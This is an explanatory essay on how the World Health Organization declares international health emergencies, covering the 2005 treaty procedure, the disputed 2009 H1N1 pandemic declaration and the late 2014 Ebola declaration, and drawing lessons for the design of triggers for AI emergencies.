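# Timing and credibility of international public health emergency declarations, and what they show about triggers for an AI emergency

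## How the World Health Organization declares an international emergency

A public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) is a formal warning about a disease or other health hazard that threatens to cross borders. Only the Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO), the health agency of the United Nations, can declare one, with advice from an Emergency Committee of outside experts. This power comes from the International Health Regulations (IHR), a binding treaty on the international spread of disease. WHO's member states revised the treaty in 2005, and the revised version took effect in June 2007.

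If the Director-General waits too long to declare an emergency, health workers lose the weeks in which they could still have contained the outbreak. If a declared emergency turns out to be minor, governments may take the next declaration less seriously. Given the same information, a lower threshold for declaring an emergency leads to fewer late declarations but more false alarms.

People who plan for AI emergencies study this mechanism because they face the same choice and have no comparable institution. An AI emergency is an event involving an AI system that threatens severe harm across borders and needs a rapid joint response. In *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency*, Jon Truby asks who would decide that an AI incident had become an emergency, and cites the IHR as one of several treaties with pre-agreed triggers and named coordinators. His proposed definition includes cases where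 officials only suspect that AI is involved, so that governments could act before they have forensic proof. The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, lists WHO's Emergency Committee as a model for AI emergency response in its 2025 report, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*.

A trigger is a stated condition that starts a declaration, or a review of whether to declare. Speed is a large part of its appeal. According to *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), which borrows from pandemic planning, the US federal government might have only days or weeks to respond effectively. *Breaking the deadlock* (2026), from the London policy institute Chatham House, draws on past crises, including COVID-19, and its case studies suggest that the scale of harm often depends on how fast governments respond. Chatham House therefore recommends domestic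 contingency powers that start automatically once pre-defined conditions are met. The International Health Regulations (IHR) contain triggers for review, but none that makes a declaration automatic.

Much of the AI planning concerns loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, contain or shut down an AI system. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, treat it as a distinct emergency-planning problem. People disagree about how severe the situation must be for the term to apply. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) compares two official definitions. The International AI Safety Report reserves the term for systems outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires only that people lose the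 ability to "reliably direct" a system, and some products already on the market might plausibly meet that definition. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from cases where it would be impossible. An emergency trigger based on the European definition would probably be met far more often than one based on the Safety Report's.

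### From a list of diseases to a definition

Before 2005, the treaty required governments to report only listed diseases. The 1969 regulations listed cholera, plague, yellow fever and smallpox, and WHO shared the reports in a weekly bulletin so that other countries could take precautions. The eradication of smallpox in the late 1970s reduced the list to three. *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations* (Baker and Fidler, 2006) points out that the old rules also limited surveillance to information that governments supplied. Heymann, in *ESWI pandemic preparedness summit* (2022), recalled that some countries failed to report outbreaks because they wanted to avoid sanctions that would hurt their economies.

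The World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of WHO's member states, had wanted a revision since the mid-1990s, but the work took most of a decade. Then severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a new coronavirus disease, spread from southern China to more than two dozen countries in 2003. SARS was not on the list, so under the 1969 text a government with SARS patients had no treaty duty to report them. The text also gave WHO no basis for relying on anyone else's reports. Heymann dates the intensified phase of the revision to 2004, and *Use of Revised International Health Regulations during Influenza A (H1N1) Epidemic, 2009* likewise credits SARS with pushing the Assembly to act. The Assembly adopted the new regulations on 23 May 2005.

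The revision replaced the list with a requirement that states report any event that may constitute a PHEIC, whatever its cause. The *Descriptive review and evaluation of the functioning of the International Health Regulations* calls this a major innovation and notes that it covers chemical and radionuclear events, as well as agents that nobody has yet identified.

Article 1 of WHO's *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005) defines a public health emergency of international concern as an event that meets three conditions: it is extraordinary, it poses a public health risk to other states through the international spread of disease, and it may require a coordinated international response.

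None of these parts sets a numerical threshold, such as a count of deaths or a rate of growth, and the treaty leaves "extraordinary" undefined. A "public health risk" is a likelihood of an event that may harm the health of populations. Because the test concerns future harm, ten cases of a new disease can meet it when a large epidemic of a familiar one may not. The word "potentially" makes the test even easier to meet, since nobody has to show that countries need to coordinate today.

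The treaty defines a PHEIC as an extraordinary event "which is determined", under the treaty's own procedure, to have these features. Whether an outbreak is legally a PHEIC therefore depends on whether the Director-General has declared it one, regardless of how many people it kills or how quickly it ends. Critics who call a declaration a false alarm need to judge it by some standard other than the legal definition.

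### From a national report to a declaration

The procedure below comes from the 2005 text. Amendments adopted in 2024 changed parts of the procedure and appear in WHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024).

It starts inside a country. Annex 1 obliges each state to build the capacity to assess urgent reports within 48 hours of their reaching the national level. The assessors then apply Annex 2, a decision chart. A few diseases skip the chart, and a state must always notify WHO of them: smallpox, polio from wild poliovirus, human influenza of a new subtype, and SARS. For everything else officials answer four questions:

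- Does the event do serious harm to people's health, or threaten to?
- Is it unusual, or did it come as a surprise?
- Is there a considerable risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a considerable risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade because of it?

A state must notify WHO if it answers "yes" to any two of the four questions. A serious and unexpected event therefore qualifies even if it looks purely local. The test is deliberately broad and should let through many events that never become emergencies. The last question makes the risk of travel or trade restrictions a reason to report, whereas fear of such economic damage used to keep governments silent.

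A state has 24 hours to notify WHO, counted from its assessment of the event rather than from the first case, so a ministry that is slow to assess is not yet late in notifying. Under the UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol*, the British focal point (the office that every state must keep reachable at all hours for WHO) seeks sign-off from the health ministry and notifies WHO within 24 hours of confirmation for diseases on the always-notify list. If doctors strongly suspect such a disease but the laboratory has not yet confirmed it, the office may discuss the case with WHO but does not have to.

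WHO does not have to wait for a government to report an event. Article 9 allows it to consider reports from other sources, such as a hospital or a newspaper, and Article 10 then requires it to ask the state concerned to verify them. The state has 24 hours to reply and provide the information it has. If the state rejects WHO's offer to help assess the event, WHO may share what it knows with other countries when the size of the risk justifies it. This was the main fix for the weakness that Baker and Fidler describe, though it does not give WHO the right to enter a country to investigate.

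Article 12 lists five things the Director-General must consider when deciding whether to declare an emergency, without assigning weights to them: information from the affected state, the Annex 2 chart, the Emergency Committee's advice, the scientific evidence, and an assessment of the risks of harm to health, international spread and interference with international traffic.

Once the Director-General thinks that an emergency is under way, he or she must consult the affected state about this "preliminary determination". If the two agree, Article 12(2) requires the Director-General to ask the Emergency Committee for its views on appropriate temporary recommendations, the non-binding advice that accompanies a declaration. It does not require the Director-General to ask the committee whether an emergency exists. If the two have not agreed within 48 hours, Article 12(3) requires them to follow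 the Article 49 procedure, in which the committee gives its views and the Director-General decides.

So the state's consent changes the procedure, but the state cannot veto a declaration in either case. The article is less clear on whether the committee must give advice before a declaration that the state accepts. Paragraph 2 implies that it need not, but paragraph 4 lists the committee's advice among the things that the Director-General "shall consider" in every determination. One way to reconcile them is to read paragraph 4 as requiring the Director-General to consider the committee's advice only if it has given any. The question mattered in practice in May 2026, when the Director-General declared an Ebola emergency before the committee had met.

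Articles 48 and 49 give the Director-General most of the control over the committee. The Director-General picks its members from a standing roster of experts, convenes it, sets the agenda and supplies the information. At least one member should be an expert nominated by the affected state. That state may present its case to the committee but may not ask for a postponement to do so. The committee then sends its views to the Director-General, who "shall make the final determination" and must send all states both the decision and the committee's views.

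The treaty has no voting rule for the Emergency Committee and requires it to provide only a brief summary of its deliberations. The Review Committee, a separate body that examines how the regulations work, decides by majority and must attach any dissenting opinions to its report. *Emergency Powers in Response to COVID-19* (2020) records complaints that the emergency procedure is opaque and that it is binary, with the PHEIC as the only level of alert. Both complaints follow fairly directly from the treaty's text.

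### What a declaration sets off

After declaring an emergency, the Director-General must issue temporary recommendations, but nothing else is required. ASIL Insights (2024), a bulletin of the American Society of International Law, explains that the Director-General may issue them only after determining that a PHEIC exists. Article 18 allows recommendations ranging from "no specific health measures are advised" to medical examination, contact tracing, quarantine and refusing entry to travellers. Under Article 17, the Director-General must prefer measures that are no more restrictive of trade or intrusive to people than the reasonable alternatives.

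Temporary recommendations lapse after three months unless the Director-General renews them, for up to three months at a time. Each renewal goes through the committee again, so the emergency is reviewed regularly while the recommendations remain in force. The recommendations may not outlast the second World Health Assembly after the declaration.

A declaration also allows WHO to share what it learns from notifications with every state party. Before then, WHO must generally keep this information between itself and the state that sent it, unless certain other conditions hold, such as confirmed international spread. Once the Director-General has declared an emergency, WHO may also offer the affected country further help, including on-site teams of experts.

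Beyond that, the effect is attention. A rarely used alarm from a global body gives ministers, donors and journalists a reason to look at an outbreak they might have ignored. How much they then do is up to them, because the treaty's legal force runs out quickly:

- **Orders.** Article 1 defines temporary recommendations as "non-binding advice". States may impose stricter measures than WHO recommends if they can justify them on scientific grounds.
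- **Money.** A declaration releases no guaranteed funds. WHO has had a Contingency Fund for Emergencies since 2015, which aims to release up to US$500,000 within 24 hours, but the clock there starts with a request for money, according to the German Federal Ministry of Health's *Glossary 5C Health Emergency Simulation Exercise*.
- **Sanctions.** A government that turns travellers away, or delays them for more than 24 hours, owes WHO an explanation. WHO may ask it to reconsider. The treaty provides no penalty if it refuses, and arbitration binds only states that have accepted it.

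*A legal mapping of 48 WHO member states' inclusion of public health* (2024), a review in the *Lancet*, found that only 16% of the countries it examined refer to the PHEIC in national legislation, while 37.5% refer to a pandemic. (The title gives 48 countries and the abstract 28, but 37.5% is a whole number of countries only if the total is 48.) In most of these countries, then, no statute names the Director-General's announcement as a trigger for the government's emergency powers, whereas Chatham House wants activation to be automatic for AI.

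The weak enforcement does the most harm when a country is deciding whether to report an outbreak. The 2005 revision made failing to report a breach of the rules and gave WHO other ways to learn of outbreaks. But a country that reports promptly may still lose tourists and export orders when its neighbours overreact, and the treaty offers it no compensation.

### An invented outbreak, day by day

Suppose a new respiratory illness appears in a port city, and the number of people infected doubles every week from a single case on day 0. By day 23, when a hospital's report reaches the national health ministry, about ten people have caught it. Three have died, and two of the sick are nurses.

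The ministry uses its full 48 hours to go through Annex 2. The impact is serious, given the deaths and the infected staff. The event is unexpected, because every laboratory test for known viruses has come back negative. Officials disagree about international spread, and no country has yet restricted travel. The first two "yes" answers are enough, so the ministry notifies WHO on day 26.

On day 28 a sailor falls ill in a neighbouring country, which informs WHO within 24 hours. The Director-General now knows that a new disease has killed people, infected health workers and reached a second country. By day 30 he or she believes that the outbreak meets all three parts of the definition, and calls the coastal country's government.

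If the government agrees that there is an emergency, the Director-General can, on one reading of the rules, declare it that same day and ask the committee what to recommend. In this example, the government objects because a declaration would empty the port. The 48 hours allowed for reaching agreement run out on day 32, and the committee meets on day 33 to hear the government's objections. Its members disagree about whether one exported case is enough to justify a declaration, and the Director-General declares an emergency that evening. Isolation wards and contact tracing don't stop the growth in cases until day 54.

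| Day | Event | Infected so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | First infection | 1 |
| 23 | Report reaches the ministry | 10 |
| 26 | Ministry notifies WHO | 13 |
| 30 | Director-General consults the government | 20 |
| 33 | Declaration | 26 |
| 54 | Control measures take hold | 210 |

### Two kinds of error and three kinds of delay

A false alarm is a declaration for an event that turns out not to have warranted it. If investigators found on day 40 that the illness came from a toxin in one batch of shellfish, which the sailor had also eaten, and had never passed between people, the day 33 declaration would look like a false alarm. But the Director-General would not necessarily have judged badly, because the pattern of cases on day 33 pointed to an infection. Hindsight could also mislead if the control measures had worked at once and the outbreak had ended at thirty cases, because critics might then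 say that it was never dangerous.

A late alarm is a declaration made after the time when it could have done most good. This also rests on a guess about what would have happened otherwise, and it is easy to blame the declaration for time that people lost elsewhere. It helps to cut the delay into pieces:

- **Detection delay** is the time from the start of the event to the first official alert, 26 days in the example.
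- **Decision delay** is the time from that alert to the declaration, here 7 days.
- **Response delay** is the time from the declaration to effective action, here 21 days.

With weekly doubling, a delay of *d* days multiplies the number of infections by 2^(*d*/7). The decision delay doubled the outbreak, the response delay multiplied it by 8, and the detection delay multiplied it by about 13. These figures are made up and real outbreaks grow less evenly, so the example can't establish which delays are usually longest. It does show why the date of a declaration alone is a poor measure of how well an alarm system worked. An instant decision on day 26 would have saved only a week, and only if the wards had also opened a week sooner.

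The treaty's deadlines cover only five of the 54 days in the example: 48 hours for the national assessment, 24 hours for the notification and 48 hours for the consultation with the affected state. The treaty sets no deadline for the Director-General to form a preliminary view or convene the committee, and none for the response.

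## Influenza in 2009 and the charge of a false alarm

Margaret Chan, then Director-General of WHO, declared the first PHEIC on 25 April 2009 over a new virus, influenza A (H1N1) 2009, which newspapers called swine flu because it contained genes from pig influenza viruses. On 11 June she separately announced that the virus had reached phase 6 of WHO's pandemic scale and that a pandemic had begun. Most people who caught it recovered without treatment. By early 2010 several European governments had ordered far more vaccine than their citizens wanted, and politicians were accusing WHO of exaggerating the threat to the benefit of vaccine manufacturers.

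Most of the criticism concerns the June announcement of phase 6. The pandemic phases were separate from the PHEIC, which is a treaty procedure. They had their own criteria and came from planning guidance that WHO first published in 1999, before the revised IHR existed. Some governments had tied large purchases to phase 6.

### From the first reports to phase 6

On 18 March 2009 Mexico's surveillance systems detected an unusual number of influenza-like illnesses, according to *Use of Revised International Health Regulations during Influenza A (H1N1) Epidemic, 2009*. Mexican officials began discussing the outbreaks with WHO's regional office for the Americas on 11 April, and notified it of a potential PHEIC a few days later. On 18 April the United States notified WHO of two infected children in California. WHO therefore took two weeks at most to reach its decision, but more than three weeks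 had already passed between the first signal in Mexico and the talks with WHO.

An independent committee led by Harvey Fineberg, an American health policy scholar, later reviewed the whole response. According to its report, WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011), Mexico had nearly 1,000 mostly unconfirmed cases and 59 deaths on the eve of the declaration. The Emergency Committee met by telephone on the afternoon of 25 April, heard from both countries and agreed that the event was a PHEIC. It left the pandemic phase at 3 and asked for better data. Hardiman (2012) writes in *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations* that the Emergency Committee met within 48 hours of the decision to call the meeting, and takes this as a sign that the new procedure could work.

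Chan asked all countries to watch for unusual outbreaks of influenza-like illness and severe pneumonia. From 27 April she also advised them not to close borders or restrict travel, but some did. Several countries banned pork from North America, although WHO said that pork was not a source of infection, and one ordered all its pigs culled. Others quarantined North American citizens whether or not they had been exposed to the virus. Mexico suffered heavy economic losses for reporting its outbreak.

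Meanwhile the phase went up. The 2009 guidance set out these conditions:

| Phase | Condition | WHO's decision |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Sporadic cases or small clusters, without enough spread between people to sustain outbreaks in a community | Kept on 25 April |
| 4 | Spread between people that can sustain outbreaks in a community | Announced 27 April |
| 5 | Sustained community outbreaks in at least two countries of one WHO region | Announced 29 April |
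| 6 | The same, plus at least one country in another WHO region | Announced 11 June |

WHO had designed phase 4 around an operation called rapid containment. Health workers would distribute antiviral drugs widely in the affected area, isolate the sick and quarantine their contacts to stop a pandemic at its source. According to the mathematical models behind the idea, they would have three weeks at most. By the time Chan announced phase 4, the virus was already in Canada, Spain and the United Kingdom, and the Emergency Committee advised her that containment was impossible.

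After declaring phase 5, WHO sent its stockpile of three million courses of oseltamivir, an antiviral, to Mexico and 71 poorer countries. The shipments arrived between 7 and 25 May. This was probably the clearest practical gain from the early alarm, and it depended on WHO having already packed the stockpile and rehearsed the delivery plan.

WHO took another six weeks to move to phase 6. By 18 May Japan had reported 129 confirmed cases, Spain 103 and the United Kingdom 102, all outside the Americas. But phase 6 required sustained spread within a community, and *Use of Revised International Health Regulations during Influenza A (H1N1) Epidemic, 2009* notes that governments with sizable case counts attributed them to travellers. *The handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (Flynn, 2010), a report for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, says that China, Britain, Japan and about a dozen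 other countries urged WHO to be very cautious about the announcement because they feared panic. By 9 June there were 26,563 confirmed cases in 73 countries. Two days later the Emergency Committee unanimously advised moving to phase 6.

### A scale of geographic spread

Under these rules, a new influenza virus no worse than a cold could have reached phase 6 if it caused outbreaks in enough countries. Keiji Fukuda, WHO's senior official on influenza, tried to explain this to journalists on 9 June. He granted that people would expect a higher phase to mean more concern, but said it would only mean "greater spread of the virus".

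National plans did not make the same distinction. Governments had written them with avian influenza H5N1 in mind, a virus that killed about 60% of people with confirmed infections but rarely spread between people. Klaus Stöhr, who ran WHO's pandemic preparedness work until 2007, later said that the planning had always assumed "a severe public health event". Flynn quotes him as saying that, by declaring phase 6, WHO told governments to start their plans "whether they thought it was urgent or not". In hindsight, Stöhr thought WHO had not needed to go to phase 6 so early and had misread the evidence over the summer from the southern hemisphere, where it was winter.

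Before the pandemic, WHO's advisers considered a fixed severity index based on the share of patients who die, but WHO rejected it because the figure would vary too much between countries. It chose instead to rate severity as mild, moderate or severe, and to report this rating with the pandemic phase without letting it affect the phase. On 28 April, WHO staff judged that they had too little data to use even this scale. On 11 May, WHO's website described "very mild illness in otherwise healthy people" outside Mexico, and on 11 June Chan called the pandemic moderate.

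She meant that most patients recovered without medical care and that most hospitals were coping. But WHO had never defined "moderate" in numbers, and it used the same words for one patient's illness and for the pandemic as a whole. Fineberg's committee, in its report for WHO, considered the lack of a consistent and understandable measure of severity one of the main failings of the response. It also accepted that severity was hard to measure. Early on, Mexico admitted every patient to hospital to stop the virus spreading, which made its admission figures look alarming, while countries with few beds reported low figures.

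The evidence available that spring did look bad. Of 899 patients in Mexican hospitals between late March and 1 June, 58 became critically ill. These 58 were disproportionately young, and 41% of them died. But patients in intensive care are a poor guide to how infected people fare in general, and nobody knew how many people had caught the virus and stayed at home. In August 2009 scientific advisers to the US president still considered 30,000 to 90,000 American deaths a possible scenario. The midpoint of that range was about five times the actual death toll.

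### The wording that changed on 4 May

Until 4 May 2009, a page on WHO's website described an influenza pandemic as causing epidemics worldwide "with enormous numbers of deaths and illness". WHO removed that phrase later that day, and on 5 May it added a statement that pandemics "can be either mild or severe". Nothing on the page showed that it had been edited. A WHO spokeswoman later called the old definition an error.

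In January 2010, Wolfgang Wodarg, a German epidemiologist and member of the Council of Europe's assembly, argued that WHO could declare the pandemic only because it had changed the definition and lowered the threshold. Flynn largely agreed, writing that WHO had dropped the criteria of impact and severity when it revised its guidance in May 2009.

The older documents don't support the claim very well. Fineberg's committee compared the three editions of the guidance in its report for WHO. The 1999 edition did mention severity. It said WHO would declare a pandemic when outbreaks in several countries showed that serious illness and death were likely "in at least one segment of the population". The 2005 edition, which was in force when the virus appeared, defined phase 6 as increased and sustained transmission in the general population. It listed severity of illness only among the factors that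 might help separate phases 3, 4 and 5. A mild virus could therefore have reached phase 6 under the 2005 rules too. The new virus arguably met even the 1999 test, given what was happening to young adults in Mexican hospitals.

The dates also count against Wodarg. WHO began the revision in November 2007, posted a draft for public comment in October 2008 and received more than 600 comments, all before anyone knew of the virus. It put the finished text online on 25 April 2009, not in May as Flynn states. By an unlucky coincidence, it declared the PHEIC the same day.

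Flynn's narrower complaint holds up much better. He thought it highly inappropriate for WHO to change its public description of a pandemic just as one was approaching, and in a way that people could reasonably see as secretive. Fineberg's committee reached nearly the same view. It accepted the explanation that WHO's web manager had been correcting a page that confused pandemics in general with an H5N1 pandemic, but it found that by making the change without notice WHO had "invited suspicion of a surreptitious shift in definition".

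### Contracts that started with phase 6

Several European governments had signed what Flynn calls "sleeping contracts" with vaccine makers, which would take effect when WHO declared a pandemic. Some were signed in 2006 and 2007, after the scare over avian influenza. Governments wanted these contracts because the world could not produce nearly enough vaccine for everyone, and a country without one risked waiting behind the countries that had one. In 2009 the first doses arrived about five months after governments ordered them. A government that waited for good data on severity before ordering would have received its vaccine after much of the autumn wave had passed.

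France, for example, ordered 94 million doses, enough for 47 million people at two doses each, and later cancelled 50 million. By March 2010 it had vaccinated 5.7 million people. Flynn puts the final vaccine bill at €365 million, or about €64 per person vaccinated. France still had 25 million doses that would expire at the end of the year.

WHO's announcement explains only part of that surplus, and some of these doses would have gone unused even if the alarm had been well judged. Regulators and manufacturers had expected each person to need two doses, but trials showed that one was usually enough, which made half of a two-dose order unnecessary. The virus for the vaccine grew poorly in chicken eggs, so supplies stayed short until people had stopped worrying. Many people also doubted that the vaccine was safe or needed. In December 2009, Germany, France, the United Kingdom, Italy and Ireland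 were all reporting that only about 10% of their populations had taken it.

National forecasts added to the impression that officials had raised a false alarm. According to Flynn, the British health department first forecast about 65,000 deaths (ministers had presented this as a worst case), cut the forecast to 1,000 at the beginning of 2010, and had recorded 360 deaths by that January.

Poland bought almost no vaccine. Its government identified two million people at high risk and set money aside for them, but the health minister, Ewa Kopacz, refused the manufacturers' terms. They wanted to sell only to the government, at two to three times the price of seasonal vaccine, and to make it fully responsible for side effects. Critics of WHO treated Poland as the country that had stayed calm. The refusal saved money, but Kopacz faced the same uncertainty as everyone else, and her decision might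 have looked reckless if the virus had been deadlier.

The vaccine surplus was also a problem of rich countries. WHO's review committee notes that many populations had little or no access to vaccine at any point in the pandemic. WHO eventually delivered 78 million donated doses to 77 countries, after long negotiations over legal liability and local regulation.

### The charge of commercial influence

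PharmaTimes' *Pharma slammed over “the pandemic that never was”* reports that Wodarg called the episode a "false pandemic" and "one of the greatest medicine scandals of the century". In December 2009 he had tabled a motion titled "Faked pandemics" in the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE), which was then made up of national parliamentarians from 47 countries. PACE gave the inquiry to Paul Flynn, a British Labour MP, who held two public hearings and visited WHO in Geneva. When he presented his findings in June 2010, he said "This is a pandemic that never really was", according to PharmTech's *WHO May Have Overrated H1N1 Pandemic*.

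The full assembly endorsed the conclusions on 24 June. In its statement that day, PACE (2010) said there was "overwhelming evidence" that WHO had vastly overrated the pandemic, and said that large sums of public money had been wasted. The resolution it adopted, PACE's *Handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (2010), also blamed the European Union's health bodies and national governments, which later accounts tend to omit.

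Flynn's evidence of commercial influence is circumstantial. Vaccine makers had a strong interest in a pandemic declaration because of the sleeping contracts, and the bank JP Morgan estimated that they would make $7 billion to $10 billion in profit from H1N1 vaccine. WHO worked closely with industry, had changed its wording at a suspicious moment, and would not say who sat on the Emergency Committee. These facts show a motive and an opportunity, but not that a company influenced Chan or her advisers, and Flynn himself mostly wrote of suspicion and of possible undue influence.

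The *BMJ*, a British medical journal, published firmer evidence on 4 June 2010, the day Flynn's committee adopted his report. Deborah Cohen and Philip Carter reported that scientists who helped write WHO's 2004 guidance on vaccines and antivirals in a pandemic had also done paid work for companies that made those products, and that WHO had not published these ties. This was direct evidence of conflicts of interest, but it concerned advice on stockpiling drugs given five years before the outbreak. Cohen and Carter did not show that the payments changed the advice or led to the declaration of phase 6. Chan wrote to the journal within days to deny that commercial interests had played any part.

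WHO could not answer questions about conflicts of interest on the Emergency Committee, because it was keeping the members' names secret. It said it wanted to protect them from outside pressure. WHO usually withheld the names of expert panel members until the panel had met, but most panels met for a single day, while this one advised for more than fifteen months. When WHO released the names on 10 August 2010, the day Chan ended the emergency, it emerged that five members and one adviser had declared potential conflicts. WHO had judged none of these serious enough to exclude anyone. Hardiman, who worked in the WHO department responsible for the IHR, later conceded that the secrecy "was not helpful".

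Fineberg's committee worked for about a year. He seemed unlikely to lead a whitewash, because in 1978 he had criticised expert panels for drifting into "group think" over swine flu. Flynn quoted that passage with approval, but objected that John Mackenzie, the chair of the Emergency Committee, was also a member of the review. Mackenzie resigned from the review before it finished, and its report lists him among the witnesses.

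The committee interviewed WHO staff, advisers and company representatives, and read WHO's internal documents. It found no evidence "of attempted or actual influence by commercial interests" and noted that no critic had produced any direct evidence. It also pointed out that WHO had delayed phase 6 until community spread in several regions was undeniable, which is hard to reconcile with the charge that it rushed the declaration to benefit drug companies. The committee thought WHO's decisions were better explained by public health officials' usual instinct to err on the side of safety.

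Interviews and WHO's own files are good evidence of how WHO reached its decisions, but weaker evidence about private conversations that nobody wrote down. Still, at some point the accusers have to produce evidence of their own. The committee expressly did not assess whether the response was worth its cost or how individual countries had behaved, so the review that people often cite against Flynn did not really answer his complaint about wasted money.

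On WHO's conduct the committee was fairly tough. Its report for WHO includes these criticisms:

- WHO consulted only the chair, vice-chair and rapporteur of the Emergency Committee before moving to phase 5.
- The phase system had more stages than there were different responses to them.
- WHO stopped its routine press conferences after phase 6, when it most needed to explain what the phase meant.
- It did not manage or disclose its advisers' conflicts of interest in good time.
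- Accusations about industry appeared in July 2009, and WHO first replied to them in December.

According to IP-Watch's *Committee Nears Final Review of WHO Performance on H1N1 Pandemic* (2011), Chan stressed that the draft report had cleared WHO of declaring "a fake pandemic in order to line the pockets of industry", and she attributed the weaknesses to larger problems in the international system.

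### Counting the dead

By late April 2010, laboratories had confirmed 17,919 deaths worldwide, the figure available to Flynn. This count made the pandemic look very small because it included only deaths confirmed by a test, and most people who die of influenza are never tested, especially in countries with few laboratories.

In 2012 Fatimah Dawood and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases* that the virus caused about 284,000 deaths in its first year of circulation, roughly fifteen times the confirmed count. About 201,000 of these were respiratory deaths and 83,000 were cardiovascular. Their model combined data on how many people fell ill with data on how many of the sick died, and adjusted for the higher risk of death from respiratory disease in poorer countries. The range for the total was wide, from about 150,000 to 575,000, because good data were scarce from Africa and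 South-East Asia, which accounted for about half of the estimated deaths.

This death toll is still far below those of the 1957 and 1968 pandemics, for which WHO gives one to four million deaths each. It is close to the 250,000 to 500,000 deaths a year that WHO then attributed to seasonal influenza, but the people who died were much younger. Dawood and colleagues estimated that about 80% of the respiratory and cardiovascular deaths were among people under 65, whereas seasonal influenza mostly kills older people. According to American estimates in the report for WHO, the risk of death was seven times greater than in a typical season for children and twelve times greater for working-age adults.

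The PHEIC was fairly clearly not a false alarm. A new virus of unknown severity was spreading between countries and killing young adults, and governments needed to share samples and information. These conditions met the treaty's test, and would have met it even if the virus had faded away in May. Phase 6 was also accurate by its own definition, since the virus had caused community outbreaks in more than one region.

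People misunderstood what phase 6 meant. To a finance minister or a newspaper reader, "pandemic" suggested something like 1918, and WHO's own web page had encouraged that reading until 4 May. The announcement was wrong if taken as a forecast of catastrophe, although Chan had called the pandemic moderate in the same speech. "False alarm" reasonably describes the public's experience of 2009, but it is misleading when applied to the decisions of 25 April and 11 June.

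### What went wrong with the trigger

Critics most often fault the scale for ignoring severity, and this is also the hardest fault to fix. If phase 6 had required severe illness, officials at WHO would have had to guess or wait in June 2009, because there was no reliable measurement of severity. Severity remained very uncertain well past the date when countries had to order vaccine. Fineberg's committee therefore recommended leaving severity out of the definition of a pandemic and reporting it separately, using several indicators, such as hospital admissions and deaths, and stating the uncertainty.

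The automatic contracts did more of the financial damage. They required governments to buy vaccine once phase 6 was declared, although phase 6 reflected how far the virus had spread rather than how severe it was. The officials who declared it were not paying for the vaccine. A contract might instead have reserved a place in the production queue at phase 6 and let the government set the quantity some weeks later. Manufacturers would presumably have charged for that flexibility, though they did eventually let several governments cancel part of their orders. The automatic emergency powers that Chatham House proposes for AI face the same difficulty, because they would work well only if the condition that triggers them measures whether a response is needed.

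WHO could have published its advisers' names and interests in April 2009 without slowing any decision, and doing so would have taken away its critics' best argument. By the time it published them, more than 200 members of the European Parliament had signed a petition for the Parliament to hold its own inquiry. Some observers later blamed WHO's hesitation over Ebola in 2014 on the criticism of its 2009 response.

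WHO's *Role of the IHR in the H1N1 Outbreak and Response* records that the World Health Assembly backed all fifteen of the committee's recommendations in May 2011. One was to simplify the phases, perhaps to three: baseline, alert and pandemic. WHO's 2013 interim guidance, *Pandemic Influenza Risk Management*, has four: interpandemic, alert, pandemic and transition. More importantly, it separates the global phase from national action and asks governments to act on their own risk assessments. WHO later added a standard method for rating an influenza virus by how easily it spreads, how ill it makes people and how much strain it puts on health services, but the PHEIC kept its single level. WHO also began to publish the names of Emergency Committee members while they were still serving.

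## Ebola in West Africa, 2014: the late alarm

Ebola spreads through contact with the blood or other body fluids of people who are sick with it or have died of it. An epidemic that began in Guinea in December 2013 infected more than 28,000 people and killed more than 11,000, nearly all of them in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. Margaret Chan, who had declared the influenza emergency of 2009, declared a PHEIC on 8 August 2014. By then the outbreak had been public for 138 days, and the main reviews agree that she acted too late. Her reasons for waiting are less clear, and the number of lives an earlier declaration would have saved is even less certain.

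### From 49 cases to 1,711

WHO announced the outbreak on 23 March 2014, in two sentences on its website. Guinea had identified 49 cases, according to *Strengthening the Detection of and Early Response to Public Health Emergencies* (Siedner, Gostin and colleagues, 2015). Two days later, staff wrote to WHO's director for Africa that the virus was new to Guinea, that health workers were dying, and that infections had already been reported in Liberia and Sierra Leone. The Associated Press (AP) later obtained this memo and many other internal documents, and CBS News published the AP's full account as *Political considerations delayed WHO Ebola response, emails show*.

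On 31 March Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), a medical charity treating Ebola patients in Guinea, said it had never seen an Ebola epidemic spread over so many places. In early April WHO's spokesman, Gregory Hartl, publicly denied that the outbreak differed from earlier ones. At a press conference the same month, however, WHO drew attention to an "unprecedented outbreak". A panel of outside experts led by Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam, later complained that WHO never followed this up with a consistent message (Ebola Interim Assessment Panel, 2015).

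WHO's own specialists sided with MSF. In mid-April Jean-Bosco Ndihokubwayo, of the Africa office, wrote to Geneva that they were seeing "the tip of an iceberg" and asked for half a dozen experienced responders. Many workers at a hospital in the capital, Conakry, had been exposed to the virus. WHO sent Pierre Formenty, one of its leading Ebola experts. His teams found patients all over the city with no link to any known case, which meant the virus was spreading without the tracing teams' knowledge.

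On 4 June Lucien Manga, a WHO scientist, told the agency's Geneva headquarters that senior staff in Africa had proposed declaring an international emergency. Later that month MSF said the epidemic was out of control. On 24 July WHO raised the epidemic to grade 3, the top of the internal scale it uses to organise its staff and money. The Emergency Committee met for the first time on 6 August and advised a declaration, which Chan made two days later. According to WHO's *Ebola Virus Disease in West Africa (2014-2015) IHR Emergency Committee*, the committee met nine times before she ended the emergency on 29 March 2016.

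| Date in 2014 | Event | Reported toll |
|---|---|---|
| 23 March | WHO announces the outbreak | 49 cases |
| Mid-April | WHO's Africa office asks Geneva for help | At least 100 deaths in Guinea |
| 4 June | Geneva hears of the proposal to declare an emergency | About 425 cases, the previous record for an Ebola outbreak |
| 8 August | Chan declares the PHEIC | 1,711 cases, 932 deaths |
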